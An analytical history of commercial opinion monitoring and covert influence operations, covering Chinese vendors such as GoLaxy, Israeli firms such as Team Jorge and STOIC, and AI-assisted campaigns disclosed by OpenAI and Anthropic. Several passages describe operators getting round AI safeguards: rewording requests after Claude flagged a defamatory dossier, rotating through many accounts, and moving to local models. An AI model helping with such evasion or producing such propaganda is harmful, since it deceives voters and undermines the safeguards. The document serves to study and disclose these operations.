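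Drawing on more than 3,000 procurement documents and a dozen interviews, Ong, Nie and Lee (2026) conclude in *Outsourcing Surveillance* that the Chinese state bought opinion monitoring from companies because it lacked the technical skill. With their help, the state could let some discussion continue and stop the rest, which is harder than blocking everything.

Much of the basic product resembles the brand-monitoring tools that Meltwater and Brandwatch sell in the West. Meltwater also supplied some of the data. China Daily, the state newspaper for foreign readers, paid annual fees to Meltwater and two other Western companies.

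### Alerts, then commenters, then automatic comments

The simplest addition to monitoring is an alert. In 2018 one buyer listed five kinds, for posts that spread quickly, contained a sensitive word, came from an influential person, appeared on a troublesome website, or coincided with an anniversary such as that of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Tianjin Center for Disease Control and Prevention wanted to watch 5,000 "sensitive" accounts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter.

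Shijingshan, a district of Beijing, required its warnings to be at least 80% accurate. One reading is that the software must judge 80% of posts correctly. If 100 of the 10,000 posts about the district in a week were real trouble, the software would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 1,980 others, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. This helps explain why the Beijing Traffic Police, in 2019, also asked for at least three analysts working day and night to check the results by hand. The police expected 10 to 15 bulletins a day.

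Many vendors also advise clients on how to respond to public opinion. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan whom police had punished for warning others about a new virus, died of Covid-19 in February 2020. Within hours, a company called Warming High-Tech had drafted a report for "relevant central authorities" about the grief and anger online. The company was still only monitoring opinion, but its report recommended that officials send more help to the affected regions, praise Li's contribution and shut down rumours from foreign forces.

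Most local governments cannot delete posts from the big national platforms, which gave them a practical reason to want comments from vendors as well as advice. One of Hou's interviewees said officials used to pay technology companies that knew the platforms' editors to get posts removed, until a law banned the practice in 2015. Some then turned to attacks that overload a critical website until it goes offline. But anybody can post a comment, and an office that learns of a complaint from its vendor within 15 minutes and has 48 hours to respond may well ask the same vendor to help with the response.

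The government already had people posting for it. A study led by the political scientist Gary King, whose method Crimson Hexagon sold, estimated that they wrote nearly half a billion comments a year. Chinese internet users call these commenters the "Fifty Cent Party", after the fee they supposedly earn per post. But the study found that most were government employees who posted alongside their regular jobs, for example in a local tax bureau (Boing Boing, 2016). The Communist Youth League separately organises some 20 million part-time volunteers.

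Vendors sold software to manage all these people. "Army Dog", from the Beijing company Zhongke Dianji, lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate when and where comments appear, and check who has done the work. In 2019 the Beijing High People's Court wanted a system that would also mark its commenters:

- Only original comments scored, and a comment of three characters or fewer got nothing.
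- A comment earned fewer points the longer its writer took to post it after receiving the task.
- A comment that an administrator chose to save earned three points.
- A comment that alluded to internet commenting lost six points, and the system would not publish it.

The last rule penalised commenters who exposed the operation. The court also wanted 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 on other sites for its staff to post from, and capacity for at least 700 people to make 5,000 posts an hour. That is about seven posts an hour each, which a person can easily type. A court that comments on its own cases through thousands of accounts posing as ordinary citizens is running an influence operation by both the researchers' definition and OpenAI's. ChinaFile calls the notice a particularly extreme example. It shows only what the court set out to buy, and the court may not have received or used everything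 on the list.

Other buyers wanted software to do some of the posting. In 2017 the Lanzhou traffic police described using both human commenters at the city's internet news centre and a program called Eagle, from the company Eefung, to "guide public opinion". Eagle would recognise negative posts and bury them under automatic replies and "likes" for other content. Jeffrey Knockel of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, pointed out that such a program hides posts without deleting them, so their writers may never know they have been censored.

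These programs could not write much. Liucheng's propaganda department wanted its vendor to supply a library of comments, sorted by topic, for staff to review before use. Companies have since built language models such as DeepSeek's R1 into their products, and these models can write a new comment for each post without a library. But Ohlberg finds that most systems still depend on human operators. One vendor, Beijing Wisdom Star, lists the main features of its "smart" commenting system as monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

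It is hard to tell how well these campaigns work. During the Covid-19 outbreak, officials hired companies such as Urun Big Data Services to flood social media with distracting posts. The China Project's *More than just censorship* reports that one district of Hangzhou claimed to have calmed the city with fake posts that drew over 40,000 views. Hangzhou has more than ten million residents, so at most about one in 250 can have seen them.

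But flooding may succeed without changing anyone's mind. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told ChinaFile that a good post used to spread before the censors deleted it, but "now, you are writing into a garbage can."

The vendors moved from monitoring public opinion to trying to shape it, but "drift" describes this history only in part, because they did so mostly for their existing customers, who had wanted to guide opinion all along.

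### Why the firms went abroad

Chinese citizens and emigrants use Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and a scandal about a Chinese city can start there as easily as on Weibo. Local offices therefore wanted vendors to cover foreign sites. The committee that maintains Tiananmen Square sought a firm to look for "sensitive information" about the area in Chinese-language media overseas. The police in Tieling, a small city in the north-east, wanted to post on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from thousands of accounts, with some of the posting automated. Ohlberg calls this an extension of domestic practice, which seems right, since a city police force has no obvious role in foreign policy.

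National bodies had larger aims and see foreign platforms as a place where China competes with the West. The armed forces and spy agencies run campaigns there. In 2017 the Xinhua News Agency wanted to improve a system for tracking foreign "opinion leaders", with a component for their "guidance and control". The Washington Post (2022) found that China was turning a major part of its domestic monitoring network outward. The newspaper's reporters reviewed documents for more than 300 government projects since the start of 2020, including orders for software that collected data on foreign targets. One, a $320,000 program for state media, searched Twitter and Facebook to build a database of foreign journalists and academics. Another, for $216,000, helped the Beijing police analyse what people in the West said about Hong Kong and Taiwan.

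In China, the firms can often get a post deleted, directly or through the censors. They generally can't do this on foreign platforms, so they have to join a discussion there if they want to change it.

### GoLaxy from milk powder to "GoPro"

GoLaxy grew out of a software laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, and its chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. Defense One (2025) says GoLaxy was founded in 2010, but the company was already selling a Public Opinion Monitoring System to governments and companies on its website in 2009.

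The website's example was the previous year's milk powder scandal. The dairy company Sanlu had sold infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk appear richer in protein. At least six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. GoLaxy offered to spot such a crisis early and help the client manage it. Early warning of parents' complaints can help a dairy recall the milk, but it can also help the dairy or a city government keep the complaints from spreading.

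In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of internal documents in Chinese from the company GoLaxy, apparently leaked by an employee unhappy about pay and conditions. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that Goldstein identified them by pasting sections into a language model. He then asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to study them, though Benson was sceptical at first. The documents became public in August and are available in Goldstein and Benson's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

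Some of the pages are a pitch for the Smart Propaganda System, or "GoPro", apparently aimed at the academy's leaders. The system has four parts. The first follows political events and the mood on social media, and the second identifies influential people in a debate. The third uses AI to write and restyle text for a chosen audience, and the fourth posts it through hundreds of fake accounts that staff control from one screen. Apart from the fake accounts, the system is close to the cycle that the soda company and the candidate follow.

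The table separates what the files record GoLaxy doing from what they propose or advertise. It draws on The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei.

| Subject | Recorded as done | Proposed or advertised |
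|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | Used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's policies | Nothing reported |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | Identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts, picked out about 3,000 key people, and pushed messages that played down opposition to the new security law | Nothing reported |
| Taiwan | Compiled files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household records; analysed 634,448 items in one week before the January 2024 election; recommended divisive messages | At least 100 personas speaking Mandarin, Taiwanese and English; lists of at least 1,000 "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective" figures each |
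| United States | Collected profiles of members of Congress and more than 2,000 other public figures | A dashboard for following elections |
| GoPro as a whole | Unclear whether it ever wrote and sent posts automatically | Finding targets in real time, writing content and "rapid counterattacks" |

Even the middle column rests largely on GoLaxy's own papers, which it wrote partly to impress its sponsors. SCL's brochures are a reason for caution about such claims, and no regulator has seized GoLaxy's computers to check them. The company wrote that GoPro had already had "certain political effects", but gave no evidence that outsiders can check. The Covid-19 campaign visibly failed, as public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon the policy that GoLaxy was defending.

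In December 2023 GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could use to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters, but it isn't clear who sent them, if anyone did. The party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency in January 2024 but came out of the election weaker. The Times found that former officials and experts disagreed about whether the effort had worked.

The number of American lawmakers GoLaxy profiled is also uncertain. The Times reports profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and Goldstein and Benson write of "at least 117". All the members listed in the files were Republicans. Doublethink Lab describes a dashboard that gathers data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 voting members. Both could be right, but the repeated 117 suggests that someone may have misread the number. The files do not show how detailed the profiles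 were or what GoLaxy meant to do with them, and anyone can assemble a good deal about a politician from public sources.

Former American officials told The Times they had seen no evidence that GoLaxy ran influence operations in the United States. In an essay in the same newspaper, quoted on Schneier's blog, Goldstein and Benson described the company as active only in Asia and the Pacific but warned that it was preparing to expand.

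The two researchers went further in other respects, calling AI-driven propaganda "operational", and Benson described GoLaxy's fake profiles to The Record as realistic and "very, very tailored". The Record adds that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek to animate the profiles, but the evidence for that is thin. Most of the files are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek's models were widely known. The Times based its report that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek on the company website's description of its public platform. Vanderbilt University (2025) was more careful, writing that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" its campaigns.

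### GoLaxy's denial

GoLaxy told The Times that it had not built a "bot network" or done any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said its products relied mainly on open data and that it did not specially collect data on American officials. It called itself a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no affiliation with any government body.

GoLaxy's claim of independence is its weakest. Its website said that the Academy of Sciences had founded it, and Sugon, a state-controlled computer maker, is an investor. One page of the files lists clients including the Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit in Fuzhou that runs psychological operations against Taiwan. Former American officials said that intelligence agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work for the Ministry of State Security. After The Times contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from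 its website. Defense One notes, however, that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, and close ties do not prove that the company ran any particular campaign.

GoLaxy's denial of a "bot network" is harder to judge. Doublethink Lab confidently attributed four social media accounts to the company, partly because engineers named in the files followed or had befriended two of them. These accounts contradict a claim to have no fake accounts, but four are too few to show that GoLaxy ran a large network.

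### What holds the industry back

Ohlberg concludes from the files that GoLaxy struggled to create personas on platforms such as Facebook and was short of money. The accounts researchers found were at an early stage and did not seem to belong to a sophisticated campaign. An investment database valued the company at $44.2 million in August 2022, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

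Other firms face much the same difficulties abroad. They designed their products for a country where the government controls the platforms. Western platforms, which GoLaxy's papers call "uncontrolled" environments, look for coordinated fake accounts and remove them. The firms also have few staff who write foreign languages well. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations, considers GoLaxy "incredibly important" but asked whether the Chinese could do what they say they can.

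Language models should help most with the shortage of foreign-language writers, since one operator can now produce fluent posts in many languages. Operators still need accounts that people trust and readers who notice the posts. Some Chinese propagandists have also tried American models, including ChatGPT, but OpenAI says the ChatGPT users' posts about tariffs and data centres had little or no effect, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026).

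Crude accounts can do damage without good English or a convincing persona. Ohlberg points out that a network can report a critic's posts in bulk until the platform takes them down, or fill a discussion with junk at a sensitive moment. In November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid-19 restrictions, Chinese spam accounts on Twitter made news of the protests harder to find. Mass reporting and spam are much closer to what the firms' customers had been buying in China.

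## Influence sold as a service and the arrival of AI models, 2014 to 2026

Chinese monitoring companies sold covert commenting mostly to government offices that already bought their monitoring. Elsewhere, firms sold much the same service to anyone who could pay, including candidates, governments and companies involved in disputes. Several of these firms looked like ordinary marketing or consulting businesses.

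SCL had dealt with one such supplier. Before Nigeria's presidential election of March 2015, SCL worked for supporters of the incumbent, Goodluck Jonathan, who went on to lose. Former employees later told The Guardian that Israeli contractors had offered them hacked material about Jonathan's opponent. In 2023 reporters identified one of these contractors as Tal Hanan, a former special forces officer who called himself "Jorge".

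### Archimedes Group, Team Jorge and STOIC

Archimedes Group, a company in Tel Aviv, advertised "winning campaigns worldwide" and promised to "change reality according to our client's wishes". In May 2019 Facebook banned the firm and removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events that its investigators had traced to it. The operators had posed as local people and local news outlets, mostly in African countries such as Nigeria, Togo and Tunisia. About 2.8 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, though nobody knows how many of those were real people. The firm had spent around $812,000 on Facebook advertisements since 2012.

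The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council think tank, examined the pages about Nigeria's 2019 election. One, titled "Make Nigeria Worse Again", mocked the opposition candidate, Atiku Abubakar. Another seemed to support him. The researchers suspected that the second page existed to gather his supporters so that the firm could later show them material attacking him. If they were right, voters who liked the fake fan page had identified themselves as targets for the other side. Abubakar lost by nearly four million votes, so these pages are unlikely to have decided the result.

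Hanan's group had no public name, so the reporters who exposed it called it Team Jorge. In the second half of 2022, three journalists from Radio France, Haaretz and TheMarker posed as consultants whose client wanted to delay an election in an African country, and secretly filmed Hanan's sales pitch. Forbidden Stories, a French organisation that continues the work of murdered and threatened journalists, coordinated the investigation, which about thirty news outlets published in February 2023.

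Hanan's public business was a security consultancy, Demoman International, which appeared on an Israeli defence ministry website that promotes exports. In private he offered hacking and fake accounts. He showed the reporters what looked like the Gmail and Telegram accounts of people working for a Kenyan presidential candidate. He also showed them software called Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS), which he said controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. Some had Amazon accounts and credit cards to make them look like real people.

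By his count, the group had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and won 27, a success rate of 82%. Nobody has verified the list, and a firm could reach that rate by working mostly for favourites. He quoted the reporters €6 million to €15 million to interfere in an election, but according to leaked e-mails he had asked Cambridge Analytica in 2015 for $160,000 for eight weeks' work in a Latin American country.

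The reporters tested AIMS by asking Hanan to spread a rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on TikTok, had died. He did, and the hashtag led them to his accounts. The Guardian and its partners then found accounts linked to AIMS in campaigns in about twenty countries, most of them over commercial disputes. They gave a sample of the accounts to Meta, Facebook's owner, which removed them and connected them to a defunct Israeli firm that it had banned in 2019, a description that fits Archimedes. Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

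STOIC, also in Tel Aviv, called itself a political marketing and business intelligence firm and advertised a system that would write targeted content and distribute it automatically. The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter noticed its network in early 2024. That May, Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts whose operators had posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens in the United States and Canada. They had commented on the war in Gaza beneath posts by politicians and news outlets, and real users often replied that the comments were propaganda. The network's Facebook pages had about 500 followers in total. The New York Times reported a week later that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the work for about $2 million, which the ministry denied.

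OpenAI named STOIC the day after Meta did. The firm had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments. It had also asked them to invent people of a chosen age, sex and location, variables that marketers use to describe their existing customers.

### How to rate an operation

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI disclosed five influence operations, including STOIC's. BTW Media's *OpenAI thwarts 5 covert influence operations using AI models* says the others came from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI rated none of the five above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a scale from 1 to 6 that its competitor Anthropic now also uses.

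Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online propaganda, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. "Breakout" means that people outside the operation's own accounts pick up its material. The categories are roughly these:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on only one.
3. It breaks out on several platforms.
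4. Mainstream news media carry it.
5. A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it.
6. It provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call to violence.

The scale is practical because an investigator can usually see where a post has spread but can't see whether it changed anyone's mind. However, it measures the kind of place a story reached, not how many people read it. Two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) show how much these can differ.

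In the first operation, a group of users in several countries, including a for-hire operator in Pakistan, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian under arrest in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Their instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. After the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone wrote about Rudnev, they attacked it in comments on its music posts. Their Facebook pages had a few hundred followers each, but some regional news sites published their articles, so OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 4.

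The second case involved Rybar, a Russian propaganda network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI rated it at the top of Category 3, below the defenders of the cult leader, because no mainstream outlet had picked up its material.

Rybar's case also included something close to a controlled experiment. The main user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X from different accounts. The most successful, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least successful, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. Because the same model wrote both tweets in response to the same prompt, the difference came almost entirely from who posted them. Views also varied widely for videos from "Stop News", an earlier Russian operation that used an AI newsreader. OpenAI (2025) counted 63,300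 views for its most popular TikTok video and 87 for its least popular. Researchers have found that AI models can be very persuasive in conversation, but an operation must first reach an audience.

The same Rybar user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, setting up a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, placing paid articles in French-language media, and supplying a network of accounts to amplify them. The most ambitious proposal had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals, so Rybar may never have sold these services.

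### From listening tools to "cyber special operations"

In February 2025, OpenAI reported a case it called "Peer Review", in which users who probably worked in China had asked ChatGPT to write sales material for a social media listening tool. According to the pitch, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, and reported on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities, including the security services. Geofeedia had offered a similar service to American police a decade earlier. The ChatGPT users also had the model correct the tool's code, though the tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anybody can download. OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had received a report from the tool.

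Operators used ChatGPT here for copywriting and office work, and have continued to do so. In October 2025 a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included fake accounts complaining about the cost of living and e-mails from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked for help with the wording of a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

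That request allowed OpenAI to check the claims. Its investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, alongside cartoons of Takaichi. None of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. The platforms had probably removed some of the evidence, since the user said they had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

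The user called this work "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. In one update the user counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments. An admission of failure on this scale is fairly credible because officials usually inflate their results to superiors, as GoLaxy probably did in its papers.

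The same reports also described harassment, including mass complaints to platforms about critics' posts. Operators said they had posted insults to provoke Hui Bo, a Chinese dissident on X, into replying, and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. They also said they had set up dozens of accounts in Hui's name to mislead anyone searching for the real one. When OpenAI looked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search returned a string of impostor accounts. OpenAI could not establish that the complaints had caused the restriction.

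### The data centre and tariff campaigns

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy. The social media team of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the first. Posing as Americans of various backgrounds, they wrote comments and drew comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories about power prices.

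Much of their planning would have suited any brand. One of their work reports discussed Facebook's groups, hashtags, recommendation system and advertising tools. It recommended combining unpaid posts with advertisements and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. The personas were to build a following with lifestyle content first. The plan also called for backup accounts and for keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination, which an ordinary brand would have less reason to do.

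Users in the second campaign had ChatGPT write comments and draw cartoons against American tariffs, with instructions to show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. They also asked for assessments of public opinion about protests, school bullying, petitions and traffic enforcement in China, the same subjects that local police buy monitoring for. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. Users also asked for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT responded with 500 words of general advice on storing data and gave no ideas for collecting it.

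A Chinese police bureau might once have bought a monitoring system from one vendor and a commenting system from another. In this case, a small group of users tried to get both the design for a monitoring system and the content for a commenting system from one chatbot subscription. Each step is an ordinary request, and no salesperson has to decide whether to take on the client.

OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category 1 and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. It still devoted a whole report to the two campaigns, and it had a stake in the subject because it needs data centres. Local opponents of data centres could now be compared to Chinese propagandists. OpenAI does call the debate legitimate and says the operators exploited existing concerns, which deserves as much attention as the headline.

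### Advertising agencies with a language model

In 2025 Anthropic reported on another commercial operation, which had used its model, Claude, to run over 100 fake political personas. Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas* describes how the operation kept each persona consistent by recording its activity and political views in a structured file, and how the personas responded with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots. The operation had at least four separate parts, probably run for different clients.

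The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. An automated system had Claude rewrite real journalists' articles with a political slant, then published them under the names of invented reporters. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Every request specified the exact length and three or four internal links, because the articles were also meant to raise the sites' search rankings, a standard service of such agencies.

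On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic suspects that someone with an interest in the conflict paid for them, but could not identify any customer. Its evidence that the agency sold influence is therefore indirect, and consists mainly of the way the sites' politics changed from place to place, which no single political cause would explain.

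The second firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri of Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, marketed as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Its developers had used Claude to load census figures and millions of voter records, and to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by their tensions over race, religion and royalty. Simulmatics had done something similar with 480 types of voter, but BBS also had about 1,000 fake X accounts to deliver its messages, which behaved normally for a while before the operators used them. A dashboard let a user set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. The developers also invented dossiers accusing an opposition politician. When Claude flagged one as defamatory, they reworded their requests and carried on.

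A million artificial views persuade nobody directly, because no one watched anything, but they may make a politician look popular or impress the client. Marketing firms sell "engagement" as a sign that people are paying attention, whereas BBS sold view counts with no real viewers behind them.

One person in Kenya, who traded as "Elkins Marketer", used Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The marketer changed only the topic to promote retail brands, using the same template word for word, with a link in every fifth post.

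The price of producing fake news must have fallen a long way for it to be worthwhile for a single operator in rural Bangladesh. Rotating through 29 Claude accounts, the operator ran a program named "fake_news_3.py" that generated 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories over about 100 runs. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, and targeted villagers with limited literacy through livestreams. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found no sign that the party was involved.

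Claude has also made it easier to study individuals. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style, and talk to the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know it was Claude. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. Unlike Cambridge Analytica, these operators could talk to people and build profiles from the conversations, though only for dozens of people. Anthropic does not know whether the operation changed what any of them thought.

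### Fake institutions and real newspapers

Several recent operations have put more effort into borrowing credibility than into posting. In one Russian case that OpenAI reported in February 2026, African news sites published commentary by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Neither the university's library nor Norway's research database had any record of him, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Investigators found 53 articles under the name.

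The Russian operators behind the International Burke Institute, which published copied articles, also listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Some researchers say the institute falsely claimed an association with them, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The deception depended on no one e-mailing a listed expert to check.

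Another Russian front was harder to detect. In October 2026 OpenAI reported on the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operators appear to have controlled it through a persona called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the centre hired people in Latin America who did real research in good faith and seem not to have known who employed them. Most of what it published was their own work. SCL's media centre in Jakarta had kept its staff uninformed in a similar way in 2000, without any AI.

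The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. The operation's targets included Ukraine's reputation in the region and politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation at the same time. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI found that campaigns that planted stories in established outlets seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports. The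 Rybar tweets fit this finding. A new persona has no audience of its own, but it reaches an outlet's readers when an editor accepts its article.

### What the ratings leave out

The table gives the companies' ratings for the cases above, where they published one.

| Operation | Signs of reach | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer | None outside the network and local influencers | 1 | Anthropic |
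| Tariff campaign, China | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 | OpenAI |
| LKM's news sites, France | Little engagement with most articles | 2 | Anthropic |
| BBS's election platform, Turkey | Millions of views by its own count, many artificial | 2 | Anthropic |
| Iranian exile group | Unknown | 2 | Anthropic |
| Invented news, Bangladesh | Videos on several channels | 3 | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 | OpenAI |
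| Rybar, Russia | 57 to 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | High 3 | OpenAI |
| Defence of Rudnev | Articles on regional news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| "Manuel Godsin", Russia | 53 articles | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Social Research Center, Russia | Stories in news outlets, by the operators' account | 5 | OpenAI |

The companies apply the scale themselves, and not always consistently. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them, which should make the operation a 2 under the rule Anthropic used for LKM. Nimmo, who designed the scale, joined OpenAI in 2024 and so works for one of the companies that apply it. He knows the scale well, but an outsider might be more willing to question whether a handful of articles on little-read websites deserves a 4.

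The companies also have an interest in how they present these operations. A report that an operation used ChatGPT and reached almost nobody makes OpenAI look vigilant and its product fairly harmless. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. The reports therefore cannot be used to tell how common such operations are or whether they have increased since 2024, because a rise in the number of cases could equally mean that the companies had hired more investigators.

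Some misuse is hard to recognise even when the company can read every word, because influence operators ask for the same help as millions of other people, such as translating a text, fixing code or setting up a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this the "gray zone". The Kenyan template would look like ordinary marketing to anyone who saw only the requests about shops. Anthropic found that operation through a tip from OpenAI.

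Even so, the companies see things that investigators of earlier cases rarely could. Britain's regulator had to seize SCL's computers to learn how it worked, and reporters had to go undercover to hear Hanan's prices. Operators now hand over their plans, budgets and instructions when they ask a chatbot to tidy them up. The companies lose this access when operators switch to models that no one is monitoring. The Chinese police user's reports mentioned tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, models that an office can run on its own machines, and the campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT. Anthropic has seen other users switch to open-source models when its safeguards hindered them, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). After Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's government, the government ran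 the platform locally on other models.

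## Laws and platform rules since 2016

Anthropic had little power over Mali's government, but a social network can cut a monitoring firm off from the data it depends on. The networks acted first, after the Geofeedia affair of 2016, and governments followed from 2017 with investigations, fines and new laws. Nearly all of these deal with how companies collect personal data or place advertisements, so they do not cover most influence operations.

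### Platform bans on surveillance tools

When Geofeedia's sales to police became public, only Twitter overhauled its rules immediately, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook Forbids the Use of User Data for Surveillance* (2017). In March 2017 Facebook told developers not to use data from Facebook or Instagram "to provide tools that are used for surveillance". The ban applies to collection, the first of the six steps that commercial and political monitoring share. Developers who break it can lose access to the data.

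Facebook's ban did not define surveillance. It is unclear whether the ban covers any sale to a police force or only tools that link people's posts to their location or race, and whether it covers a private company that monitors its critics. The American Civil Liberties Union, which had exposed Geofeedia's sales, welcomed the rule but also wanted "rigorous oversight".

A year later, Facebook suspended Crimson Hexagon while it investigated whether the firm's government contracts broke the ban. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook said it had no information about its developers' private contracts. AdExchanger's *Crimson Hexagon Regains Partial Access To Facebook And Instagram, Investigation Is Ongoing* reports that Facebook can see little of what a partner does with data after receiving it. Facebook soon restored some of the firm's access, though it had permanently banned many other companies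 over their handling of data. That may have been the right decision, since the firm's clients apparently wanted totals rather than data about individuals. But Facebook learned about both Geofeedia and Crimson Hexagon from outsiders, and enforcement that depends on outsiders will miss any firm that nobody investigates.

### Fines in Britain and a ban for Alexander Nix

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, started its inquiry from newspaper reports in early 2017 that Cambridge Analytica had worked for the campaign group Leave.EU. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) describes how the inquiry grew to cover 172 organisations and at times had more than 40 investigators working on it full-time. In February 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, gave the ICO evidence about the Facebook data.

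The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000 for not being open with users about the collection of their data and not keeping it secure. This was the maximum fine under the 1998 Data Protection Act, and equal to about six minutes of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook appealed, then settled and paid in full in November 2019. The law that replaced the Act in May 2018 allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Facebook would have been over $2 billion.

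SCL's only fine was for disobeying an ICO order, and was unrelated to the Facebook data. David Carroll, an American professor, had used his right under British law to ask for the data SCL held on him. The ICO ordered SCL to answer in full, it failed to, and its administrators pleaded guilty on its behalf. The ICO's *SCL Elections prosecuted for failing to comply with enforcement notice* gives the fine as £15,000, plus £6,000 in costs and a £170 surcharge. The ICO's closing letter to Parliament gives £18,000, which matches neither the fine nor the total. Emma's Diary, a data broker the ICO investigated in the same inquiry, paid £140,000.

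These fines were also for how data was collected. The ICO tried to change what campaigns did too, by sending the main political parties warning letters about buying marketing lists without checking where the data came from.

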